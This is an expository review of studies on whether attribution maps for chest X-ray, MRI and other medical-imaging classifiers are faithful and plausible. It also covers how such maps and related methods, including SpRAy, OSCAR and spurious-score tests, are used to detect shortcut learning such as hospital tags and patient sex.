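Early studies found that attribution maps often localise findings poorly. In 2021, Arun and colleagues tested eight methods on chest X-rays for localisation, repeatability and sensitivity to randomised weights, and every method failed at least one test. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared seven methods with radiologists' outlines. Grad-CAM generally matched the outlines best, but all seven localised findings worse than a human benchmark. Neither result shows that the maps were unfaithful, since the classifiers may have used something outside the outlines.

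In a newer audit, *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the classifier is wrong. They computed 1,528 integrated gradients maps for three classifiers, using chest X-rays from VinDr-CXR, a public collection on which several radiologists had drawn boxes around findings. On correct predictions, at most 15.3% of a map's total value fell inside the boxes.

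That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how large the boxes are. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* states that, for brain tumours, a map with no spatial information should place a share of its value inside the lesion equal to the lesion's share of the area. A score of 15% is therefore far above chance for a nodule that covers 2% of the film, but below chance for an enlarged heart that covers 20%.

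Zain and colleagues found that when a false alarm named the wrong finding, the classifier's map still concentrated on real abnormalities more than chance would predict. A reviewer would see a highlighted abnormality and might accept the wrong label. For one classifier, a Swin transformer, the researchers classed 51.4% of the missed findings as "attentive", meaning that the map highlighted the region although the classifier did not report the finding. These included every missed case of an enlarged heart, but hearts are large and central, so a diffuse map could easily cover one by accident.

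The audit mostly measures how much maps overlap with boxes, even though its subtitle describes it as a "faithfulness benchmark". Its evidence is convincing for a narrower claim, that a reviewer should not take a well-placed map as a sign that the diagnosis is right. Its rule for choosing maps excluded pneumothorax, consolidation and atelectasis.

### What neurosurgeons preferred

Jin and colleagues measured both faithfulness and physicians' opinions, on a network that grades brain tumours from four kinds of MRI image. They generated maps with 16 methods. For faithfulness, they removed the highest-ranked features step by step and measured how much faster accuracy fell than with random removal. Six neurosurgeons (five residents and a fellow) rated how well each map matched their clinical judgement. Higher is better in both columns:

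| Method | Faithfulness, relative to random | Neurosurgeons' rating (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | **0.37** | 0.1 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.29 | **0.7** |
| Grad-CAM | 0.16 | 0.0 |
| Occlusion | 0.13 | 0.6 |
| Gradient | 0.05 | 0.6 |

The method with the best faithfulness score got one of the worst ratings. The plain gradient got one of the best ratings, although it barely beat random removal on faithfulness. Across all 16 methods, the correlation between faithfulness score and rating is about −0.2, which can't be distinguished from zero with so few methods and raters.

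The ratings are weak evidence because each neurosurgeon saw maps for only two patients, one the network had graded correctly and one it had graded incorrectly. The neurosurgeons also agreed little with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.16), so asking one doctor whether a map looks right isn't a reliable measure even of plausibility.

The removal score also has problems. Jin and colleagues built a second, synthetic dataset in which the tumour's shape on one kind of MRI image always matched the label, and confirmed that the trained network relied on that image. They then measured how much of each map's value fell on the tumour in that image. No method averaged more than 0.49, and LIME, which scored best on the removal test, averaged 0.05. The two tests used different networks, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but LIME's lead on the removal test isn't enough to establish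 that it is the most faithful method.

Jin and colleagues also asked whether doctors could use implausible maps to spot wrong predictions. They scored how well each map covered the tumour, giving more weight to the kinds of MRI image that mattered most to the network's predictions. For 12 of the 16 methods, the scores differed significantly between correct and incorrect predictions, but they overlapped so much that a doctor could not have told from a single map whether the prediction was correct. This overlap matters because the neurosurgeons tended to assume that the maps were completely faithful, and accepted or rejected the network's suggestion according to whether the map looked sensible.

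A radiologist may also prefer one set of maps because of the network rather than the attribution method. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues, 2025) introduced the type of network that Poolpol and colleagues later tested. One radiologist judged 50 breast maps from each of two systems without knowing which system had produced them. Attention maps from the new transformer pointed to the core of the lesion in 26 cases, while Grad-CAM maps from a 3D ResNet did so in none. Because the two systems differed in both network and attribution method, either could be responsible for the result.

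### The case for measuring localisation

Localisation has the advantage of needing no altered images, so the replacement problem doesn't arise. A clinician can also check it for the patient at hand, whereas a deletion score averaged over a test set is weak evidence about any one film. Five of Jin and colleagues' six neurosurgeons said they would look at a map when they doubted the AI's prediction, and location is all they can judge at that point. If a map is meant to direct a second look at the scan, one that reliably marks the lesion is useful even if it doesn't show what the classifier relied on.

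Localisation can also be a proper test of faithfulness if researchers know in advance which region the network must use. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) set up such a test with about 45,000 brain MRI scans, without artificially changing the images. They trained networks to predict measurements of single brain structures, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus, after statistically correcting each measurement so that only the structure itself carried information about it. When they removed the structure from the scans, the network's predictions became almost worthless, as expected.

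On brain scans, Grad-CAM often failed to find the right structure, and LRP highlighted large areas that had nothing to do with the measurement, while SmoothGrad was consistently accurate. On ImageNet photographs, LRP and Grad-CAM did well, and SmoothGrad did worse than either. Siegel and colleagues think LRP and Grad-CAM are better suited to photographs, which have distinct objects and sharp edges, than to brain scans, where the relevant differences are subtle and diffuse.

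This is stronger evidence than overlap with a radiologist's outline, but the removal check shows only that the rest of the brain can't predict the measurement by itself. The network could still use other regions as suppressors, for instance to correct for the brightness of the scan, and some of LRP's "false positives" could correctly mark those regions. The photographs are also a weaker test, because nobody restricted the useful information to the labelled object.

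Grad-CAM's failure here and its success on breast MRI are compatible, because Siegel and colleagues' main tests used a 3D ResNet, while Poolpol and colleagues used a transformer. Kowsar and colleagues similarly found that Grad-CAM did well on medical images with the transformer but poorly on CT with the ResNet. Someone choosing a method for a hospital's convolutional network should therefore not rely on results from transformers.

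### Chest X-ray models that answer questions

Vision-language models take an image and a question and answer in words. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, tested attribution methods on six of them, after first checking that the model used the region that experts had marked. They asked whether a film showed a particular finding and kept a question only if it passed three filters:

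1. The model answered correctly.
2. The answer flipped when image-editing software removed the finding from the marked region.
3. The answer stayed the same when the software edited the rest of the film.

This left 3,940 samples across the six models and two ways of answering, directly or with written reasoning. The researchers turned each attribution map into a box and measured its overlap with the experts' box as the shared area divided by the combined area. These are some of the results for direct answers, in per cent, on three X-ray collections:

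| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| MedFocus (Xiong and colleagues' own) | **54.3** | **14.9** | **33.0** |

Gradient-weighted attention seems to score well by highlighting nearly everything, as Fake-CAM does. Its boxes contained practically the entire marked region every time, but most of each box lay outside that region, as would be true of a box around the whole film. By score, it looks like the best existing method on two of the collections, and no other existing method beat it on ImaGenome.

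Xiong and colleagues conclude that existing methods often fail to find the evidence the models use. Some of that failure comes from converting maps into boxes. When they tuned the cut-off for each method and model, the average overlap rose from 13.2% to 26.4% for integrated gradients and from 20.4% to 25.8% for occlusion. A faithful map can also score badly if the model uses only part of the region that experts marked. If the model relies on a third of the experts' box, a map that marks exactly that third scores 33%. On ImaGenome, 60% of the area that occlusion marked was inside the experts' box, but that area covered only 37% of the box. This is what one would expect if the models used only part of the box.

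MedFocus blacks out one anatomical region at a time, such as the left lung or the heart, and reports the region whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's answer. It also tests some combinations of regions. Its list of regions comes from ImaGenome, which may explain part of its large lead on that dataset. On VinDr-CXR, it was barely ahead of occlusion.

Very few questions passed the filters. Only 2.3% of the samples were both correct and tied to the marked region for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, compared with 4.9% for Lingshu-7B, a version of the same model with medical training. Some of the remaining answers were wrong, and a model may also keep its answer after an edit without guessing or using a shortcut, because a second sign of the disease is still visible elsewhere on the film. But for the great majority of the questions put to these two models, a map that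 covered the experts' box would have had no confirmed link to the answer.

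## How attribution maps are used to look for shortcuts in clinical classifiers

When a classifier does not depend on the lesion, a developer needs to know what it depends on instead. It may be a shortcut, like the chest drain in the earlier pneumothorax examples. Few researchers check. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, reviewed 173 papers and concluded that most machine learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions.)

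### Where a shortcut sits in the image

Some shortcuts are objects with a clear outline, such as a letter marker on an X-ray, a chest drain, or a plaster next to a mole. If a classifier relies on one of these objects, a faithful map highlights it, and a reader can see that the highlighted area is not the disease. Highlighting on a drain is harder to notice than highlighting on a corner marker because the drain lies against the lung, which the reader expects to see highlighted.

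Other shortcuts are properties of the whole image, such as its sharpness or contrast, or the traces that a particular scanner leaves. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, cite a case where the scanner model strongly predicted whether a film had the label "hip fracture". A faithful map of a classifier that relies on blur might be bright wherever the image has fine detail, including over the disease, and so fail to reveal the shortcut. Researchers can also look for such shortcuts without maps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks that each respond to one property, and checked whether they could separate COVID-19 films from the rest. Sharpness and contrast each separated the films in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

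A patient's age, sex or race can also act as a shortcut, and the signs of each are spread over the anatomy. Cajas and colleagues ran 13 detection methods on the internal features of seven networks, using CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. For each network, six to eight methods detected the patient's sex, but three of the 13 always give a positive result, even on random data. Of the other ten, three to five detected sex. An attribution map of a classifier that relies on sex would probably highlight parts of the chest that a radiologist also examines for disease.

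### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether pneumonia classifiers work at hospitals that supplied none of their training data. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%), partly because most Mount Sinai X-rays were of inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department.

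A DenseNet-121 trained to detect pneumonia on films from NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new films from the same two places, but only 0.815 on films from Indiana. The 0.931 is misleading because about 91% of the pneumonia films in the combined collection came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the other films. Ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, without looking at the images, gives an AUC of 0.861. This ranking doesn't help within a single hospital, where the same network scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH).

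Training on both hospitals did not make the network worse elsewhere. It scored 0.815 in Indiana, while networks trained on NIH or Mount Sinai alone scored 0.725 and 0.756, although the confidence intervals overlap. Its lower score on the Indiana films showed that its internal score was inflated.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five collections of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every collection, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

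| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new films from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on new films from the same hospitals, but it did not improve in the same way on films from Indiana. Only 39 Indiana films showed pneumonia, so the differences within the last column are uncertain. The gap between the two AUC columns is statistically significant in every row except the balanced one.

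Attribution maps played a small part in this study. Zech and colleagues trained another network to recognise the hospital, and it correctly identified 99.95% of NIH films and 99.98% of Mount Sinai films. For 100 NIH films, they computed the probability of "NIH" separately for each cell of the network's last 7-by-7 grid. On average, the probability was at least 95% in 35.7 of the 49 cells, so the network could identify the hospital from most parts of the image. The most influential spots stood out only after the researchers subtracted each map's average. One of these was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the film to mark left or right.

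These maps describe the network that recognises hospitals. They show that information about the hospital was available to the pneumonia network, but the AUCs are the evidence that the pneumonia network used this information.

Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient films from its emergency department films with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers found the reason for the network's accuracy by inspecting the films directly. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency films with black and white inverted.

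### COVID-19 films from separate sources

A systematic review one year into the COVID-19 pandemic found a lack of clinically viable X-ray models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) gives shortcut learning as a major reason. Many developers had taken all their positive films from one source and all their negative films from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on data collected in the same way to find out what the networks learned.

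Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 films, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 NIH films. The second combined 1,596 COVID-19 films with 96,270 others, all from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the first dataset did well on new films from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the second dataset also did well on new films from it and poorly on the first, so taking all the films from one region did not solve the problem.

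The task itself may differ between hospitals, so such a drop does not prove that a classifier uses a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues tested two explanations other than a shortcut. Simpler models showed the same drop, so the network's complexity was not the cause. The drop also remained when they counted a Valencia film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so infected patients with normal-looking lungs did not explain it either.

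The external films revealed a problem, and the maps suggested what it was. The researchers made the maps with expected gradients, using COVID-negative training films as the reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows drawn on published figures, the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. A generative network trained to make negative films look positive, and positive films look negative, changed the lungs but also the markers and image borders.

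DeGrave and colleagues then edited films to test two of these suspicions. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative film lowered the positive film's COVID-19 logit by 5.63 and raised the negative film's by 13.85. The increase is large enough to turn a probability of 0.1% into 99.9%, and only 4 of 1,000 swaps of random patches raised the negative film's logit more. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the film, where they tended to appear in positive films, raised the logit by 6.57. Both features can therefore change the network's output, but these tests on individual films don't measure how often they determine its diagnosis.

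Testing on films from another hospital can't reveal a shortcut that also works there. The difference in patient positioning existed in both datasets, and networks trained to recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam succeeded in both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half depended on such features.

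### Reading maps one at a time

Someone who reads individual maps doesn't need a list of suspected shortcuts, but has to recognise when a highlighted region is irrelevant, which requires knowing the anatomy and how the hospital makes its films. Reading 1,000 maps at 30 seconds each also takes over eight hours. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays* reports that DeGrave and colleagues audited hundreds of models and classified thousands of films.

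Reading only a few maps is risky. In a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School, Janizek warned that a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and show its problems clearly only over many. Readers are also likely to overlook diffuse properties and patient traits, because the highlighted regions look like ordinary anatomy.

Attribution maps can also raise false alarms. If a map highlights the image border, the classifier may be using patient positioning as a shortcut, or it may be using the border as a suppressor, to correct for positioning when it analyzes the lungs.

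### Grouping similar maps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, automated part of this work. Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), sorts a large number of maps into a few groups for a person to inspect:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of interest, usually all the images of one class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, which speeds up the comparison and removes fine detail.
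3. Build a graph that links similar maps, where the weight $w_{ij}$ of a link is the similarity of maps $i$ and $j$.
4. Use the graph's eigenvalues to decide how many clusters the maps form.
5. Inspect the images in each cluster, especially the unusual ones.

In its simplest form, the fourth step uses the matrix $L = D - W$, where $W$ contains the link weights and $D$ has each map's total link weight on its diagonal. $L$ has one zero eigenvalue for each group of maps that has no links to the other groups. If weak links join the groups, some of those eigenvalues rise slightly above zero, but a gap still separates them from the rest.

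Suppose two maps highlight the lung and two highlight a corner marker. The similarity is 1 within each pair and 0.1 between maps from different pairs, which gives

$$L = \begin{pmatrix}1.2&-1&-0.1&-0.1\\-1&1.2&-0.1&-0.1\\-0.1&-0.1&1.2&-1\\-0.1&-0.1&-1&1.2\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2. The large gap after the second one indicates two clusters.

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested SpRAy on everyday photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures in their collection had a source tag in a corner, and an older type of classifier that was not a neural network relied on the tag. SpRAy grouped the horse maps into four clusters: horses with riders; hurdles and other riding scenery; tags on upright pictures; and tags on wide pictures.

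SpRAy's second discovery is better evidence for the method, because Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tag from reading individual maps. A neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software adds to make pictures square, which in aeroplane pictures was usually plain blue sky. The researchers had missed this when they looked through maps for all 20 classes, but SpRAy's eigenvalue gaps pointed to it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

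SpRAy can be used without suspecting a particular shortcut or having labels for it, and an expert has to inspect only a few clusters. But it groups maps by the position of their bright areas, which is probably why one kind of tag formed two clusters. Chest drains vary much more in position, so maps that highlight them could be scattered over many clusters. A shortcut that the classifier uses on every image may also be missed, because no group of maps stands out. Shortcuts such as blur or contrast may not give the maps a distinctive shape.

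### Comparing a classifier with one trained on the suspected attribute

A developer who already suspects a particular attribute, such as the patient's sex, can test for it directly. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, introduced a method called OSCAR that compares the maps of three networks. The test network, $T$, is the disease classifier under audit. The attribute network, $A$, predicts sex. The baseline network, $B$, predicts the disease but learned from data in which the disease is about equally common in both sexes. OSCAR then works as follows:

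1. Compute maps from all three networks for the same test images.
2. Divide each map into regions and rank them by their average value.
3. Take the median rank of each region over all the images, which gives one ranking per network.
4. Measure how closely the rankings of $T$ and $A$ agree beyond what $B$ explains.

The last step is a partial correlation. If $r_{TA}$ is the ordinary correlation between the rankings of $T$ and $A$, and likewise for the other pairs, it equals

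$$\rho_{TA\cdot B} = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}}$$

Suppose $r_{TB} = 0.8$ and $r_{AB} = 0.6$. If $r_{TA} = 0.48$, the partial correlation is zero, because the test and attribute networks resemble each other only as much as their resemblance to the baseline predicts. If $r_{TA} = 0.8$, the partial correlation is 0.67, which suggests that the test network uses regions that matter for recognising sex. OSCAR also maps how much each region contributes to the result.

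The researchers tested OSCAR on classifiers they had deliberately biased. They trained networks to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on 10,000 chest X-rays from CheXpert. Of these, 4,975 were of women with effusion and 4,975 were of men without it, with only 25 of women without effusion and 25 of men with it. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for a ResNet-50 and 0.76 to 0.80 for another convolutional network, depending on how they divided the images. It was 0.89 for a similarly biased Alzheimer's classifier on brain MRI. As they added more of the rare combinations to the chest X-ray training data, the partial correlation fell towards zero.

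A simpler test, predicting sex from the ResNet-50's internal features, did not show which network used the shortcut, because it worked almost as well on the balanced network (AUC 0.909) as on the biased one (0.924). A network can therefore contain information about sex whether or not its diagnosis depends on that information, which also limits what Cajas and colleagues' detections can establish.

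High agreement between rankings is also imperfect evidence, because two networks can use the same region for different reasons. The lower chest, for example, contains breast tissue and is also where fluid collects. Comparison with the baseline network is supposed to account for this, but Achara and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline may also use shortcuts.

OSCAR's p-values are probably too small as well, because they come from shuffling the regions as if they were independent. Neighbouring regions have almost the same values, since a Grad-CAM map from this ResNet-50 has only 49 cells and is interpolated to full size before being divided into hundreds of regions.

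To use OSCAR, an auditor needs to know the attribute of every film used to train the attribute network, and needs enough films to build a balanced training set. The images also have to be roughly aligned, so that a region covers the same anatomy in each. The method takes little of a radiologist's time but requires training two extra networks. It can detect an attribute whose signs are spread over the anatomy, although the map may then be of little help. On CheXpert, for example, the regions that contributed to the result were scattered across the chest. OSCAR can't find an attribute that no one thought to test, and its use of medians can hide a shortcut that affects only a few films.

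### Finding several shortcut patterns in one classifier

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) addresses the problem of averaging over images by using the same three networks but calculating the partial correlation separately for each image. This gives every image two maps. The shortcut map shows where the test network agrees with the attribute network beyond what the baseline explains, and the task map shows where the test network agrees with the baseline beyond what the attribute network explains.

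The software joins each image's two maps into one row of a matrix $V$ and looks for a small number of recurring patterns:

$$V \approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a pattern, and each row of $W$ gives how strongly one image expresses each pattern. All the entries are non-negative, so the patterns combine only by addition, and an image can express several at once. The researchers used eight patterns, which they call shortcut groups, and examined the ten images that expressed a given pattern most strongly. Doing this for all eight patterns means looking at about 80 images.

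On CheXpert, the shortcut maps concentrated around the shadow of the breasts or below the lungs, while the task maps highlighted the lungs. For some patterns, the most typical films were all of women, and for others they were all of men.

The patterns also helped to predict errors. The researchers estimated each pattern's error rate on half of the test images and used those rates to rank the other half by risk. The table gives the share of all errors found in the riskiest 20% of images. A random 20% of images would contain 20% of the errors on average.

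| Task and suspected attribute | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion on X-rays, sex | 57.1% | 40.2% |
| Tumour in tissue slides, medical centre | 43.4% | 46.2% |
| Melanoma in skin photographs, data source | 40.2% | 31.5% |

The transformer misclassified about a fifth of the chest X-rays overall, so more than half of the X-rays it flagged as risky were errors. However, the researchers had again planted the biases, and the ranking depends on images whose correct diagnosis is already known. Retraining the networks also changed which images were flagged as risky. Two independently trained sets shared between 26% and 53% of their selections.

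The shortcut maps are easy to misread because a region contributes positively whether the test and attribute networks both rank it higher than expected or both rank it lower. A bright area may therefore be one that both networks used unusually little. Separating the two cases helps. Achara and colleagues found most of the recognisable structures, such as breast shadows, in regions that both networks ranked higher.

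Shortcuts that are spread across the whole image remain difficult to deal with. In tissue slides, the medical centre can affect the staining and colour of the entire image, and the attribution maps were mostly diffuse. Weakening the supposed shortcut regions inside the network did not reliably reduce the differences in accuracy between groups of images, for either tissue slides or skin photographs.

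The method also still requires someone to name the attribute to test, and it tests only one at a time. Achara and colleagues suggest first using software to search for groups of images with unusually high error rates, then looking for attributes those images share and testing each one.

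## Whether attribution maps reveal shortcuts nobody suspected

Unlike the methods from Achara and colleagues, reading attribution maps might reveal a shortcut that was on nobody's list. For that to work, five things have to be true:

1. The map is faithful.
2. The shortcut occupies a visible region of the image.
3. The inspected images contain the shortcut.
4. The reader can see that the highlighted region is irrelevant.
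5. A sound classifier, which doesn't use the shortcut, would not give the same map.

*Seeing Why* (2026) describes a case outside medicine where all five seem to hold. The researchers tested image classifiers that were designed for quantum and optical hardware and whose maps are exact by construction. In one classifier's maps, the evidence for "leopard" ran along the top edge of the picture. The researchers had planted nothing there, but the leopard pictures had a dark top row, with a mean brightness of 50 compared with 150 for the other classes. When the researchers filled the border with each picture's own average, accuracy on leopards fell to 10%, and overall accuracy fell from 62% to 47%.

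Clinical shortcuts are often harder to spot than the dark row in the leopard pictures. The row was always in the same place, at the edge of the picture, and clearly wasn't part of the leopard. The leopard maps also looked different from those of the other classes. On the training pictures, the median share of the evidence that lay in the border was 98% for leopards and 45% for the next highest class.

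### Known and visible shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a finished classifier for knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. To test whether attribution maps would help her, they trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five age groups and knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis. They planted one of three artefacts in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

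They then checked that each network used the artefact. To compute a "spurious score", they took images without the artefact that the network assigned to a class other than the affected one, added the artefact, and measured the share that switched to the affected class. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three artefacts and every class.

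The researchers compared maps with a measure of image similarity, SSIM, on which 1 means identical. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and anything above 0.75 high. They made these comparisons:

- **Known signal:** the shortcut network's map of an image with the artefact, against an ideal map that marks only the artefact. High is good.
- **Cause for concern:** the shortcut network's map against a normal network's map, for an image without the artefact. High is bad, because nothing would alert the engineer.
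- **False alarm:** the normal network's map against the shortcut network's map, for an image with the artefact. High is bad. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal map.

These are the results for hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known signal, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
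| Cause for concern, tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm against the ideal map, tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row supports the premise that the maps are faithful, at least for a tag. The ideal map may even be too strict a standard, because a high spurious score means only that the tag is enough to change the answer. On a film that really shows a child's hand, the network may use the bones as well.

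In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) ran a similar test with a wider range of methods. They trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart on films from CheXpert, and added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction to between 0% and 100% of the positive training films. For each test film, they measured the share of the artefact's pixels that were among the top 10% of the map.

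SHAP and a network called Attri-Net did best. SHAP scores regions rather than single pixels, and a small tag is likely to fit inside one region, so SHAP found tags extremely well. It did poorly on the bright lines, probably because a long thin line crosses many regions that mostly contain ordinary anatomy.

Attri-Net is a classifier designed to produce its own explanations. A generative network produces a map for each disease, and a simple logistic regression makes the diagnosis from that map. The generative network is still as opaque as any other. On the bright lines, Attri-Net was the only method whose maps people could interpret. But a hospital can't use Attri-Net to explain a classifier it already owns.

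Sun and colleagues conclude that both methods are suitable for finding reliance on a shortcut, but their test supports this only for strong shortcuts whose location is known. They scored only films on which adding the artefact reversed the prediction, so they already knew the artefact mattered and where it was.

### What an exact map leaves open

Even an attribution map computed without error may not show whether changing a suspicious pixel would change the class score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in score from the reference. It is linear if, when the model just adds up separate functions of each pixel, a pixel's attribution depends only on its own function.

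For example, suppose a model $f$ takes a single pixel whose brightness can range from 0 to 2. If the brightness is 1 in this image and 0 in the reference, completeness fixes the attribution at $f(1) - f(0)$, however $f$ behaves between 0 and 1.

| Model | Attribution | Change in score if the pixel darkens by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $f(x) = 1$ | 0 | 0 |
| $f(x) = \lvert 2x-1\rvert$ | 0 | −0.2 |
| $f(x) = \min(2x, 1)$ | 1 | 0 |
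| $f(x) = x$ | 1 | −0.1 |

An attribution of 0 or 1 is possible whether or not the model responds to small changes.

The theorem covers any rule for deciding from a map whether the model responds to a feature within some distance $\delta$ of its current value. Call the rule's specificity its worst-case probability of clearing a model that doesn't respond, and its sensitivity its worst-case probability of catching one that does. Then

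$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so no such rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof assumes that the feature can increase or decrease from its current value, and that the reference lies at least partly outside the range under test, as a black reference does for most bright pixels. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the image with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this last condition.

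"Worst case" means the worst over every function the network could represent, and training may produce only a small part of them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks on three collections of small images. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance at identifying the pixels the output was sensitive to, but so did gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME. This experiment is weak evidence about hospital tags, because it changed one pixel at a time by up to 10% of its range, whereas a tag covers many pixels and is either present or absent. SHAP's success on tags in chest X-rays is therefore compatible with the theorem.

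The theorem also has limits. Every method in the paper gives the right answer for linear models, and the gradient is reliable for small enough changes, even in complicated models. The theorem doesn't apply to Grad-CAM, occlusion or RISE, because they are not complete.

A developer can also skip the map and run the model repeatedly with different values of the feature. If the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the feature, and the developer wants to detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$, then $n$ runs give a specificity of 1 and

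$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs detect a sensitive model 92% of the time. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of pixels. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. The developer also has to know which pixels to test, so this method doesn't help find a shortcut that nobody suspects.

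### Shortcuts without a clear outline

Adebayo and colleagues knew where the blurred background was in their X-rays, but the known-signal similarity was at most 0.21 on hand X-rays and 0.31 on knee X-rays. Even a reader who had been told about the blur would have had trouble confirming it from these maps, and someone who didn't know about it would have been less likely to find it.

A brightness shortcut is even harder to spot on an attribution map, because brightness has no location. *Feature salience* includes an experiment on 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, in which the researchers darkened half the animal pictures and brightened half the vehicle pictures. A network trained on these images relied heavily on brightness. Its AUC was 0.968 on similar images, but only 0.643 when brightness no longer depended on the class.

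An ordinary map can't show that a network relies on brightness, since every pixel has a brightness. The researchers split each image into hue, lightness and saturation and measured the share of importance that went to lightness. For four of the five attribution methods, this share was higher in brightened images and lower in darkened ones, whether or not the network had learned to use brightness. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness a slightly higher share in both kinds of altered image, but only when the network had learned the shortcut.

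### Images that lack the shortcut

An audit can miss a shortcut because the reader never opens a film that contains it. If 1% of films carry a tag, a random sample of $n$ films contains none with probability $0.99^n$, which is 37% for 100 films and 5% for 300. The reader must also look at the map for the right class. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a tag that leads the model to predict "pre-puberty" has to show up in the map for that class.

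The cause-for-concern measure was meant to test whether a map of an untagged film would still look suspicious. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert anyone, but their numbers are less clear. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the shortcut network's maps and the normal network's maps was between 0.32 and 0.42 across the hand, knee and dog images. That is weak or close to it on their own scale, so the maps did differ. Only guided backpropagation gave maps that looked much alike.

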